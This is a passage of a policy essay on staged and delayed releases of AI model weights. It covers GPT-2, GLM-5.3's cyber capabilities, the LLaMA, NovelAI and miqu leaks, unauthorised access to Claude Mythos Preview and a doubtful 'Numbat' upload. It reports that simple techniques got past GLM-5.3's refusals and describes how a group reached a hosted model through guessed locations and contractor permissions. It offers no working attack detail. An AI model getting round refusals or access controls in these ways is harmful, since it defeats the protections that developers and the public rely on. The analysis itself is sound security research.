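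The estimates for Claude Mythos Preview imply that, for a single flaw, an attacker needs about seven weeks on average to prepare an exploit, while a defender needs about ten to ship a patch. Users then take another nine weeks to install it everywhere. An attacker limited to the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, needs nearly 12 weeks, so a defender with Mythos can usually ship a patch first. In the full calculation with two flaws, giving defenders a 24-week head start lowers the attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27. Withholding the model from both sides gives defenders no such advantage. Mozilla, for example, used early access to Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser.

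The numbers in the model deserve less confidence than Mozilla's result. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five security experts and estimate the success rates from published tests. They also assume that attackers do not get the new AI model until the head start ends, and a leak or theft would break that assumption.

In Commey's formula, a head start works only if defenders deploy their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. With the paper's illustrative rates, a one-year head start succeeds about 70% of the time for a typical deployment. A head start of two weeks, the length of the partner stage for GLM-5.3, would succeed about 9% of the time. If defenders are slow and attackers are fast, even an unlimited delay may achieve little, and in one example it succeeds in one case in nine.

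Delaying a release helps when there is a specific problem to fix and people are ready to fix it. Waiting six months without a plan for who will patch what mostly postpones the harm. For a biological threat, the delay might need to last years, and keeping weights secure for that long is much harder.

### The motive to steal

If a developer publishes its model's weights, nobody needs to break in to get them. The developer no longer has to protect the weights, and it avoids the other damage an intruder might do while looking for them. Publication also prevents a secret thief from gaining an exclusive advantage. If only a hostile government has a powerful model, its targets may be worse off than if they had it too.

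The calculation already includes most of the benefit of removing the motive to steal. A release avoids the expected loss from a leak, p × K, and accepts R instead, so adding that benefit again would count the same gain twice. Only the savings on security and the other damage avoided should count separately. If the developer expects a loss from secret theft, that loss also counts against keeping the weights closed, but a release does not remove the harm the thief can do, because the thief would still have the same weights.

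Releasing a model's weights may also just redirect thieves, who would still want the next model, the training code and any unpublished checkpoint without safety training. A developer that publishes last year's model and keeps this year's closed needs nearly as much security as before. The argument that release removes the motive for theft is strongest for a developer that publishes everything it trains, and few of the leading companies do.

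### Inevitability

If a leak is certain, keeping the model closed has a value of K, so a release is better whenever R is above K. This is the strongest argument for releasing a harmful model, because the developer no longer has to show that the release does any good. Supporters can also point out that rivals spread similar abilities without any theft. Commey cites a July 2026 finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

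The argument that weights "will get out anyway" depends on who would get them. A government that steals weights may have every reason to keep them secret, so theft can be likely even when a public leak is not. Shevlane and Dafoe object to judging misuse by the most capable wrongdoers, since many others have far less talent and computing power. Commey's calculations support them. The paper compares restricted access, either hosted or gated, with three kinds of release across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and counts theft and leaks among the ways to get a substitute. The share of cases in which restricted access is the best policy falls from 25% to 13% as sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster, but rises from 2.5% to 38% as misuse by opportunistic attackers increases. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities, but within the model, opportunistic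 misuse matters more than how soon a sophisticated attacker finds a substitute.

People who act on the argument that withholding is futile can also make it true. In 2019 two master's students at Brown University replicated and published a version of GPT-2, whose largest model OpenAI was still withholding, to show that a malicious person could easily do the same. Their release made withholding look more futile. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard the fact that somebody else would soon publish, and ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. This is good advice if the field can coordinate, but a developer whose rival will certainly publish next week still has to decide what its own delay would achieve.

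An eventual leak may also do less harm than a release today. Suppose that closed weights have a 20% chance of leaking each year, which makes a leak almost certain in the long run, and that the harm from a leak halves every year as defences improve and other models catch up. The first year contributes 0.2 × −10 = −2 to the expected outcome, and the second contributes 0.8 × 0.2 × −5 = −0.8. The total over all years is about −3.3, which is less harmful than the −4 of an immediate release.

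The probability of a leak, p, depends partly on the developer. A company that spends little on security and then publishes its weights because they would leak presents p as a fact, even though its own spending helped determine it. Estimating p, and how far better security can lower it, requires evidence.

### How small risks add up

Even a sound argument for one release can lead to harm when developers reuse it. Suppose a developer will publish any model that adds less than 1 unit of harm to what the latest public models make possible. Ten models that each add 0.9 would all pass, but together they would add 9. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem. Its remedy is a stable limit on tolerable risk, which a developer has to set before comparing models.

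Open weights make the problem worse because each new baseline is permanent. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore rejects comparing each open release only with earlier ones. The baseline is also not always well measured. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes it as a moving target, and reports that within weeks of an earlier release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. A comparison made at release can also miss later harm. Tse and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical if people can get past its safeguards.

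Several developers can raise total risk faster than one. *Marginal risk is BS*, a forum post, gives the example of ten companies that each increase risk by 1% in a month, for a total of 10%. It adds that a company can make any step look acceptable by dividing it into smaller ones. A commenter replied that risks do not simply add up, because one disaster may be enough. In the commenter's example, going from two reckless developers to three raises the chance of catastrophe from 86.4% to 89.3%. The commenter is right, and the example also shows that marginal risk can be small even when total risk is high.

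A model can add risk even when a similar one already exists. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that a second dangerous model leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only if attackers know about the first, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two together. The risk of accidents, such as harmful medical advice, also grows with the number of users, even if both models are identical.

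Better patching, stronger controls on dangerous materials and more resilient institutions can reduce the harm a given model makes possible, so risk does not have to rise with every release. But a developer that compares its model only with last month's releases cannot tell whether those defences have kept pace. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that shifting baselines can hide a rise in total risk across the industry. A fixed baseline would reveal the rise in the example above, because the assessment of the tenth release would have to include all 9 units. Somebody would also have to add up the risk from different companies' releases, since no developer's own assessment covers them all.

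## Staged releases so far, from GPT-2 to GLM-5.3

OpenAI in 2019 and Z.AI in 2026 both released model weights in stages and gave safety as the reason. OpenAI published much more about what it did between stages.

### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model could continue almost any text a user gave it, often convincingly for a few paragraphs. OpenAI feared people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam and abuse, so it published only the smallest of four versions. It promised to discuss its release strategy again in six months.

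| Month in 2019 | Size of the version published | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million weights | A research paper |
| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four versions |
| August | 774 million | The first version of a report on the release |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report |

OpenAI meant the text samples to help people and software learn to recognise machine-written text, and to help researchers study the models' biases. It also gave the larger versions to a few research groups before releasing them to the public. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate how credible the generated text was. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small difference between the last two scores made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. A group at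 the Middlebury Institute found that it could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for extremist ideologies. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but did not consider it accurate enough to use alone.

OpenAI also monitored public forums between releases. It saw people discussing misuse but found no strong evidence of actual misuse. This is only mildly reassuring, because a competent propaganda operation has no reason to describe its work on a forum. The Cornell result was more useful because the researchers had tested the model that OpenAI was about to publish.

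Critics objected that others could build the model themselves, and some did. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though none had published a full-size version. Later that month, two students at Brown University published theirs, after spending about $50,000 on cloud computing. So for about the last ten weeks of the delay, anyone could download a close substitute for the model OpenAI was withholding. The critics were right that the delay could not last, but it had lasted six months when the students published, long enough for OpenAI and its partners to run their tests.

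### GLM-5.3

Z.AI launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and published the weights on 28 August. Reports differ on who could use the model in between. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that only selected security partners had access, in controlled environments. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that it was available from launch through Z.AI's coding products and API. These accounts could both be partly right, since CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that Z.AI reserved the most sensitive cybersecurity functions for verified users.

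Z.AI built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from post-training, the training that follows a model's main training run. The company said the model's hacking ability had grown faster than it expected, and that it needed two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards before publishing the weights. But Axios reports that Z.AI had deliberately trained the model on cybersecurity tasks to make it better at finding flaws, so the company must have expected some improvement, though the speed may have surprised it.

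The scores below come from Z.AI's model card. The last column gives the best result for a closed model in the same comparison.

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Trigger a known flaw in a program | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | Turn flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, six-hour budget | Complete up to 869 attack-building tasks | 39 | 130 | 293 |

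GLM-5.3 improved much more at exploiting flaws than at finding them. On CyberGym, DeepSeek-V4 Pro scored 83.3%, slightly below GLM-5.3. On ExploitBench, only two closed models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored higher than GLM-5.3, and none of the others scored above 40%. The marginal risk of publishing GLM-5.3 therefore lay mainly in its ability to build attacks.

There are reasons for some caution about these scores. noze points out that CyberGym uses known flaws, so a model can do well without discovering anything new, and that results depend heavily on how much information the model gets. One older model succeeded on 3.45% of tasks with the least information and 17.12% with the most. On ExploitBench, a model can earn points by exploiting a different flaw from the intended one. Z.AI ran the cybersecurity tests itself, and on 18 August GLM-5.3 was not yet on CyberGym's public leaderboard.

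Later tests by outsiders support the claim that GLM-5.3 is good at building attacks. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Anthropic's researchers ran it on the ExploitBench flaws and got complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview produced 56. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and sells closed models, so it has an interest in making an open rival look dangerous. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. CAISI published its assessment 20 days after the weights came out, and Anthropic published its tests 12 days after that, so neither could inform the decision to release.

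### What Z.AI did in the two weeks

Little is known about how Z.AI used the delay. At launch, according to CNA, it described three protections: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the refusal training carries over to a downloaded copy.

After the weights came out, ilSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026) reported that, according to Z.AI, the two weeks had gone into safety evaluations and hardening. Cornelißen concludes that outsiders cannot judge what the delay achieved. The model card does not describe any hardening or state whether the published weights differ from the hosted version. Its cybersecurity scores are the same as those Z.AI announced at launch, and a footnote dates one of the coding scores to 14 August. The weights could be the version Z.AI had been hosting. They could also be a later version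 with more refusal training, if Z.AI did not repeat the tests or the training left the scores unchanged.

If Z.AI strengthened the refusals, it did not strengthen them much. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which presents Anthropic's tests, concludes that the model was released without meaningful safeguards and that simple techniques usually got past the ones it had. The tests did not compare the weights with the launch version, so the refusals may have been even weaker two weeks earlier.

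Several outside groups worked with the model before its launch. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names Tsinghua University, Nankai University and six security companies or laboratories, including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. It describes their work as red-teaming, which usually means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. However, the results it reports are flaws that the groups used the model to find in other people's software. These results are evidence that the model is useful to security researchers, but they don't show how it responds to a criminal.

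Tse and colleagues nevertheless present GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice, and say that Z.AI published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Three of the framework's eight contributors work for Z.AI. The framework's only source for the case is a statement that Z.AI posted on X on 14 August, the day of the launch. The weights came out two weeks later, so the statement can explain what the company planned but can't be evidence that it followed the plan.

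The framework's advice is sound, but GLM-5.3 is a poor example of it, partly because the framework sets a higher standard than Z.AI is known to have met. It recommends that developers simulate tampering before an open release and give auditors full access to the weights. It reserves the most intensive evaluation, including a third-party audit, for models that outperform the best closed models, as GLM-5.3 did on CyberGym by Z.AI's figures. The model card mentions neither a tampering test nor an outside audit.

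Z.AI had also announced the two-week schedule before it finished the assessments, so it could have postponed the release after a bad result only by breaking a public promise. In 2019 OpenAI had promised only to revisit the question after six months, which made it easier to act on what it learned.

### Whether defenders had time

When Z.AI launched the model, it also announced that its cybersecurity work with Chinese partners had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. Only 53 of these were public. The other 2,383 were under embargo, meaning the finders were keeping them secret while the software's maintainers prepared fixes. If maintainers could fix most of them before 28 August, the delay would have removed many targets before attackers could run the model in private.

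The number of flaws they fixed is not known. When noze checked Z.AI's public register on 18 August, four days into the delay, it still showed 53 disclosed flaws. Even a later count would not establish how many had been fixed, because a project may fix a flaw before anyone discloses it, and people sometimes disclose flaws that have no fix.

Maintainers probably did not finish in time. Fixing all 2,383 flaws in 14 days would have required 170 fixes a day, or about nine per project. A large, well-funded project might manage nine, but many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers. The work was also at an early stage, since My Big Plunge reports that Z.AI was notifying the affected projects at launch.

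Maintainers were already struggling before Z.AI's reports arrived. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, an April message to a security mailing list, Stanley (2026) wrote that the large projects for which he coordinates vulnerability reports had processes "bursting at the seams" under the flood of new reports. These projects allow an embargo of at most 90 days. A 90-day embargo starting on launch day would end on 12 November, 76 days after Z.AI published the weights. The two weeks between launch and publication also look short against Landolt and colleagues' estimate that a defender needs about ten weeks to ship a patch, even with a very capable model. Users then have to install the patch.

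The bottleneck is mostly human labour. noze cites a CyberGym experiment in which AI agents produced 759 crashes, from which people confirmed only nine new vulnerabilities. Z.AI's partners had already reviewed their findings and removed duplicates, which should have saved maintainers some of this work. Finders could help further by sending a proposed patch with each report, as another contributor to the mailing list suggested and Stanley agreed. Z.AI also offered some help through Open Source Shield, a programme that audits selected projects and gives them access to the model for defensive work. This is a sensible use of a delay, but Z.AI announced it on the same day as the model, so maintainers had only the same two weeks to benefit from it.

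An embargo may not protect much anyway. Jacob Bachmeyer argued in the same mailing-list discussion that people should treat flaws found by a language model as already public, because someone else who asks a similar question will get a similar answer. Lang (2026), an engineer at the software company Red Hat, quoted and supported this argument. If they are right, anyone who could run GLM-5.3 after 28 August had a good chance of rediscovering the embargoed flaws. Customers could have tried this on the hosted version from 14 August, but Z.AI could watch for it and close their accounts.

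Bachmeyer's argument also weakens the case for a longer delay. If other models can find the same flaws, keeping GLM-5.3 closed does not keep the flaws secret. Keeping it closed may still have slowed attackers who could find a flaw but needed the model's help to exploit it. Some defenders also had a longer head start from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's partners received about four months before GLM-5.3's weights came out. Fasano and colleagues report that the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with it. Any of those that maintainers had already patched were no use to someone who downloaded GLM-5.3.

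Two weeks was probably long enough for well-staffed projects to fix some urgent flaws, but far too short to fix most of the flaws on the list. Z.AI could test this by publishing the date each project fixed each flaw.

### Delays without a safety reason

Developers also delay weights for reasons unrelated to safety. Mistral AI opened a preview of Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026, with the weights reported to follow on 27 October. The company gave no safety reason for the planned three-week gap, which is a week longer than Z.AI's. As of 7 October, it was too early to know whether the company would meet that date.

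A developer gains from such a gap whatever its motive. It can correct faults that early users report, and it is the only company that can host the model until the weights come out. Z.AI had these advantages between 14 and 28 August, so the two-week delay alone doesn't show whether its concern about hacking was sincere. Completed safety tests, patched software, or a willingness to postpone the release if the tests went badly would be better evidence.

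Z.AI's handling of its smaller model also makes the safety explanation look incomplete. On 27 August, it published the 320 billion weights of GLM-5.3-Flash, which has less than half as many as the full model. OpenAI had also published smaller versions of GPT-2 first, but it waited months between releases, while Z.AI waited a day. The smaller model could still do harm. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers gave it public information about two known flaws, and that it combined them into a working exploit. This took eight hours of the model's time and 20 minutes of a person's attention, and cost $20.40.

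No model has been released both with and without stages, so it is very hard to measure what staging achieves. OpenAI found no strong evidence that people misused GPT-2, but this could be because the slow release gave others time to prepare, because the model was not much use to propagandists, or because OpenAI missed the misuse. If criminals use GLM-5.3 to exploit one of the embargoed flaws, that will not prove the delay was useless, since an immediate release might have led to more attacks.

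Comparing many staged releases with many immediate ones would not by itself show whether staging reduces harm. Developers are more likely to stage the models that worry them, so staged models could cause more harm on average even if staging reduces harm every time. A fair comparison would need models of similar ability, released at about the same time, and a way to count the attacks people carried out with each.

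## Leaks, thefts and unauthorised access so far

The best-documented leaks all involved models far weaker than the leading ones of 2026. The table lists them along with two incidents that people have called leaks without good evidence that any weights got out.

| Case | Who had lawful access | Route | What got out |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, October 2022 | The company's staff | An intruder entered its code repositories | Image models and source code |
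| LLaMA, March 2023 | Researchers whom Meta had approved | Somebody posted a torrent on 4chan | Language models with up to 65 billion weights |
| miqu, January 2024 | Mistral AI and selected customers | A customer's employee passed on the files | A compressed language model with 70 billion weights |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 40 organisations | Outsiders reached the hosted model through a vendor | No weights, according to the reports |
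| "Numbat", about November 2026 | Anthropic's staff, if the files are genuine | An anonymous user uploaded them without explanation | Unverified files |

### LLaMA

Meta began offering LLaMA, a family of four language models, to researchers on 24 February 2023. Under the terms quoted in Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta would decide case by case whether to give access to academics, industry researchers and people in government or civil society, and the licence covered only non-commercial research. The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA leak* mentions numerous Reddit comments suggesting that Meta gave access without asking much.

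Meta's restrictions on access to LLaMA held for about a week. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* reports that a torrent of the model appeared on the message board 4chan on 3 March. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023) names the poster as "llamanon" and dates the post to a Thursday, presumably 2 March. It lists only the smallest and largest models as leaked, while *Runaway LLaMA* reports that the torrent contained all four.

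Meta refused to answer The Verge's questions about whether the copy was genuine or where it came from. However, Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, compared the leaked files with the ones Meta distributed and found that they matched. So the leak gave users of 4chan the same model that Meta's approved researchers had, not an earlier or less safe checkpoint. It also removed few safeguards, because the official version had few. Meta had not trained LLaMA to hold a conversation or to refuse requests. In June 2023 the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) wrote to Meta that LLaMA would write a note from someone posing as a person's son and asking for money, while ChatGPT would refuse.

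Meta told Vice that some people had tried to get round the approval process, but that its release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness. It also tried to remove copies that users had quickly posted on GitHub and Hugging Face. On 21 March Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice against llama-dl, a repository belonging to Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who helped distribute the leaked model. Presser, who posts as shawwn (2023), says he downloaded his copy from Facebook, not 4chan. Ten days later, GitHub received a counter-notice claiming that copyright did not protect LLaMA. Neither notice could affect the torrent, because it had no central host.

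Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". CyberScoop wrote that people could easily use LLaMA to generate spam or disinformation, but that fine-tuning it for harmful purposes would take a fair amount of technical skill.

Three months later, the senators cited little misuse of LLaMA in their letter, although they wrote it to press Meta about the dangers. They mentioned people who had used the model to write Tinder profiles and automate conversations on the app, and a Stanford chatbot, Alpaca, that had given false and troubling answers before Stanford took it offline. They cited ChatGPT, a hosted model, for malware, phishing and financial fraud. The best-known criminal chatbot of 2023, WormGPT, apparently didn't use LLaMA either. SlashNext, the security company that described it that July, said it was based on GPT-J, which the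 research group EleutherAI had published openly in 2021.

There is no public evidence linking a wave of phishing to the leaked weights, so the prediction looks wrong, at least on the scale that Ladish suggested. Smaller harms are much harder to rule out, because an email does not show which model wrote it. The Decoder asked at the time whether anyone would be able to detect misuse or whether people would "simply suffer the consequences". The Verge quotes a blog post by the researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who saw no documented cases of malicious use of language models. But they wrote too early to assess the leak, and they did not count websites full of AI-generated spam as malicious.

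LLaMA was difficult to use, which may explain part of the result. Di Ferrante thought that anyone used to setting up servers could get it working with enough time and proper instructions, but his own workstation had four graphics processors with 24 gigabytes of memory each. Stella Biderman, who directed EleutherAI, called computing power the "number one constraint", because most people did not own the hardware to run the largest version. Hardware soon became less of a barrier. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that one user ran the 65-billion-weight model on a single data-centre chip, and that the computer scientist Simon Willison ran the 13-billion-weight model on a laptop with 64 gigabytes of memory.

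A more lasting explanation is that LLaMA gave fraudsters little they didn't already have. ChatGPT was already available to the public, needed no special hardware and had been fine-tuned for conversation. It refused some requests, but a message that asks a relative for money can be worded innocently. The marginal risk from LLaMA was therefore low, though this depended on what else was available in 2023.

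### What people built on LLaMA, and what Meta did next

People began adapting LLaMA within days. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer, turned the 13-billion-weight version into a chatbot on the messaging service Discord, where users nicknamed it BasedGPT and prompted it to produce hate speech. At Stanford, the Alpaca team fine-tuned LLaMA to follow instructions. Researchers led from Berkeley made Vicuna by training LLaMA on people's conversations with ChatGPT.

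The leak was only partly responsible for these models. Ortega said that he had downloaded LLaMA legitimately, and university researchers were among the people Meta had meant to supply. Without the leak, Alpaca would probably still exist, and BasedGPT might too. The leak mattered more to people who wanted to use the resulting models. To respect Meta's licence, the Vicuna team published only the differences between its weights and LLaMA's, which were useless without the original. The torrent let anyone download LLaMA's weights and reconstruct Vicuna.

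*Runaway LLaMA* points out that the leak was unfair to careful researchers, who waited for permission while people with worse intentions could use the model at once. Stanford, for example, held back Alpaca's weights while it discussed the matter with Meta. Biderman told The Verge that if people ignore the conditions under which a company shares its work, relations between companies and researchers become more hostile and releases become harder to make.

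Meta did not become more restrictive after the leak. Within days, Fortune (2023) reported that the company would continue its open research. VentureBeat reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, repeated that commitment at a staff meeting in June, shortly after the senators' letter. The next month Meta released Llama 2, including chat versions trained to refuse harmful requests, under a licence that allowed most companies to use it commercially. *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024) reports that by late 2024 Zuckerberg was pushing to build Llama into all of the company's products.

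The leak may have helped push Meta into open release by showing how many people wanted to build on the model, but the company also had its own reasons. The senators noted that Meta's chief AI scientist considered open models key to its commercial success. They also put the word "leak" in quotation marks and thought Meta should have known the model would spread. Their criticism of Meta's risk assessment is fair, since the company's own documents showed little sign that it had planned for a leak, but it is not evidence that Meta wanted one.

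### OPT-175B

Meta had shared a large language model in much the same way before. In May 2022 it announced OPT, a family of models intended to match GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Anyone could download the smaller versions, but researchers had to apply for the largest, OPT-175B, which had 175 billion weights. There is no well-known public leak of OPT-175B. In March 2023 Vice described LLaMA as the first proprietary model from a major technology company to leak to the public, which implies that OPT-175B had not leaked publicly in the ten months since its announcement.

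Stricter vetting probably does not explain the difference. Meta offered OPT-175B to the same kinds of applicant, and told Vice that it had shared LLaMA in keeping with how it had shared its earlier language models. Meta may still have checked the OPT applicants more carefully, but it published too little about either process to compare them.

Size is a better explanation, because few hobbyists could have done anything with OPT-175B except store it. At two bytes per weight, OPT-175B fills 350 gigabytes and needs at least five 80-gigabyte chips, while the 13-billion-weight LLaMA fills 26 gigabytes and runs on one. Meta also claimed that this LLaMA model outperformed GPT-3 on many tests, so a person who wanted GPT-3's level of ability had far more use for it than for OPT-175B, which is 13 times as large.

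Demand also grew between the two releases, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and made millions of people interested in language models. There was also little reason to leak OPT-175B after July 2022, when BLOOM became available. BLOOM was about the same size, with 176 billion weights, and anyone could download it without applying for access.

The number of recipients may have mattered as much as any of this. If each approved person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing the files on, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 100 recipients and about 63% with 1,000. Greater demand makes a leak more likely even if the applicants are just as honest, because the developer approves more of them. Two models are too few to separate the effects of demand, size and luck, but the comparison does show that not every gated download leaks within days.

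### NovelAI and miqu

NovelAI is a small American company that sells subscriptions to AI tools for writing stories and making pictures. On 6 October 2022, days after it launched an image generator for anime-style art, somebody broke into its GitHub account and other repositories. The company confirmed the breach and said the intruder had taken proprietary software and source code. A torrent with the image models soon appeared on 4chan. Unlike LLaMA's weights, these had no authorised recipients outside the company, so this was a theft followed by a public leak.

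People got the stolen models working very quickly because NovelAI had built them on Stable Diffusion, an image model that its developers had published that August, and hobbyists already had convenient software for running it on a home computer. They used the NovelAI weights in the same software and merged them into new anime models, which circulated under other names. The clearest victim was NovelAI, which had paid to train the models and now had to compete with free copies. It is unknown how many subscribers it lost. People could also generate images without any rules that NovelAI might set, but they could already do that with Stable Diffusion, so the theft probably added less to misuse than to the company's losses.

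In late January 2024, an unknown user uploaded a language model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. People who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of models from Mistral AI, which at the time offered its best models only through an API. On 31 January, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked the model. He said that it was an old model that Mistral had trained from Meta's Llama 2 and distributed "quite openly", and that the leaked version was compressed and watermarked.

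Mistral took the leak lightly. Mensch left a comment on Hugging Face suggesting that the uploader might consider crediting the company, and did not demand that the files be deleted. Users converted the compressed weights back into a format suitable for fine-tuning and published their own versions, though the conversion could not restore the precision lost in compression. There is no public record of serious harm from miqu. Mistral had little to lose from the leak, because it already had better models and anyone could download the Llama 2 weights that miqu was built on.

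Mistral had chosen its early customers and presumably had agreements with them, but one employee was still able to leak the model. The watermark could help Mistral recognise its model, but it did not stop anybody from using it.

### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, people used Anthropic's Mythos model without permission and without needing a copy of it. Landymore's *Rogue Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Dangerous New Mythos AI* retells Bloomberg's account, which relies on an unnamed source. The users belonged to a private Discord group that looks for information about unreleased models. They guessed where Mythos was online from the way Anthropic had stored earlier models, some details of which had come out in a data breach at another AI company. The source also claimed to have permission to use Anthropic's evaluation tools through work for a contractor. The group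 gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model.

Anthropic opened an investigation. The group had reportedly used Mythos regularly, but no serious harm came to light. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also mentions the guess about the model's location. Its title shows that people readily use "leak" even when outsiders got access to a model but not its weights.

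The incident is still relevant to the security of weights, because a thief could exploit the same kind of weakness. The group relied on a current or former contractor's permissions and a predictable naming habit. A more careful group might have hidden its use of the model for longer.

### Numbat

Around 1 November 2026, an anonymous Hugging Face user, burner22, offered files in *numbat* described as an unfinished checkpoint of Anthropic's next Mythos-class model. The user claims that the model has about 14 trillion weights, that training was 93% complete (step 1,830,000 of about 1.96 million), and that it has had no safety training. The Hugging Face page listed 5,846 downloads in the previous month, but that count doesn't show how many people downloaded all 7.72 terabytes.

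The main evidence offered is the name "numbat", which burner22 says appeared in a comment in the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic did leak that code by accident, as Nolan (2026) reported in March in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*. The name is therefore weak evidence, because a forger could have read the same code seven months before the upload.

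burner22 also points out that the files are consistent with one another and that every number decodes correctly. Software can generate files that pass these checks and contain nothing useful. Size proves just as little. In a Hugging Face discussion, Aleem, in *Irresponsible*, complained about another gigantic upload in which every weight was zero.

Hugging Face counts 6.8 trillion weights, about half the number claimed, but this apparent contradiction may have an innocent explanation. The files use NVFP4, which stores each weight in four bits and adds an eight-bit scaling number for every 16 weights, for an average of 4.5 bits per weight. At that rate, 7.72 terabytes would hold about 13.7 trillion weights, which fits the claim. NVFP4 packs two weights into each byte, so a program that counted each byte as one weight would find roughly half as many.

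The explanation for the file format is more suspicious. Nvidia designed NVFP4 for its own chips, but burner22 says Anthropic's evaluation team converted the checkpoint to this format to run it on Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Software could make the format work on those chips, but it would be an odd choice. burner22 also refuses to explain where the files came from.

Running the model would be the best test of whether it is genuine. burner22 warns users to expect raw output because the model has had no further training, which could serve as an excuse if the output is poor. But a genuine model 93% of the way through its main training should continue a paragraph fluently, so gibberish would expose a fake. Just holding the weights would take 97 chips of 80 gigabytes each, which would cost about $2.4 million at the early-2025 price of $25,000 a chip. The test would also be a security risk, because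 one of the suggested ways to load the model runs program code supplied by burner22, and offering a famous company's secrets is a good way to lure people into running malicious code.

No known public statement from Anthropic or independent test has settled whether the Numbat upload is genuine. It is more likely a fake than a leak, because a forger could have produced all the evidence offered for it. It does not belong in a count of leaks until somebody verifies the weights. If the weights are genuine, the case would be much more serious than LLaMA, because the model would be far more capable and there is no official version to compare it with.

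### Missing cases

Public leaks are easy to count because the people responsible wanted others to have the files. Even after the NovelAI theft, somebody posted the models. A government or criminal group that steals weights for its own use doesn't want to share them. The recorded cases therefore come mostly from enthusiasts and are a poor guide to how often professionals succeed.

The NovelAI case also seems to contradict the finding by Bengio and colleagues that no theft of weights had been confirmed and publicly documented by December 2025. Their review probably left it out because it covers general-purpose AI, and NovelAI lost specialised image models. Counts of thefts therefore depend on their definitions. Some lists overstate theft instead. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, combines Chinese companies' alleged use of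 mass accounts to extract Claude's abilities with the accidental publication of about 500,000 lines of Claude Code. Neither event involved a loss of weights, but a reader who counted titles would record a stolen model.

The models leaked so far are also too weak to show what a leak would do now. People feared that LLaMA would be used to write spam, whereas Anthropic described Mythos as able to break into every major operating system and web browser when a user directs it to. NovelAI's and Mistral's leaked models were adaptations of models that anyone could already download, so neither leak could have added much harm. Their mild consequences are reassuring about similar leaks, but are almost no guide to what would follow the loss of a model whose abilities are not yet public. Such a model is also a more attractive target. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*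 observes that Mythos significantly increased the incentives to steal Anthropic's weights.

The record is also not enough to calculate a leak rate, because that would require counting the gated downloads and private partnerships that did not leak, and these rarely make the news. OPT-175B is remembered as a model that did not leak mainly because people had a reason to ask about it after LLaMA.

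## Experiments on whether safeguards last once weights are out

Experiments are a better guide than the LLaMA leak to how well safeguards last in outsiders' hands, because the official LLaMA model had so few. Leaked and officially released weights both lack the protections on the developer's servers, so any safety advantage of a prepared release must come from the weights themselves. The developer may have trained the model to refuse dangerous requests or kept dangerous knowledge out of it, and the leaked checkpoint may lack one or both protections. Researchers test these protections by attacking them and measuring how much protection remains.

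### Testing the model an attacker would make

Before launching a hosted model, a company can test roughly the system that customers will use. But anyone can retrain an open-weight model after its release, so a test of the released version may measure how readily the model complies with requests rather than what it can do.

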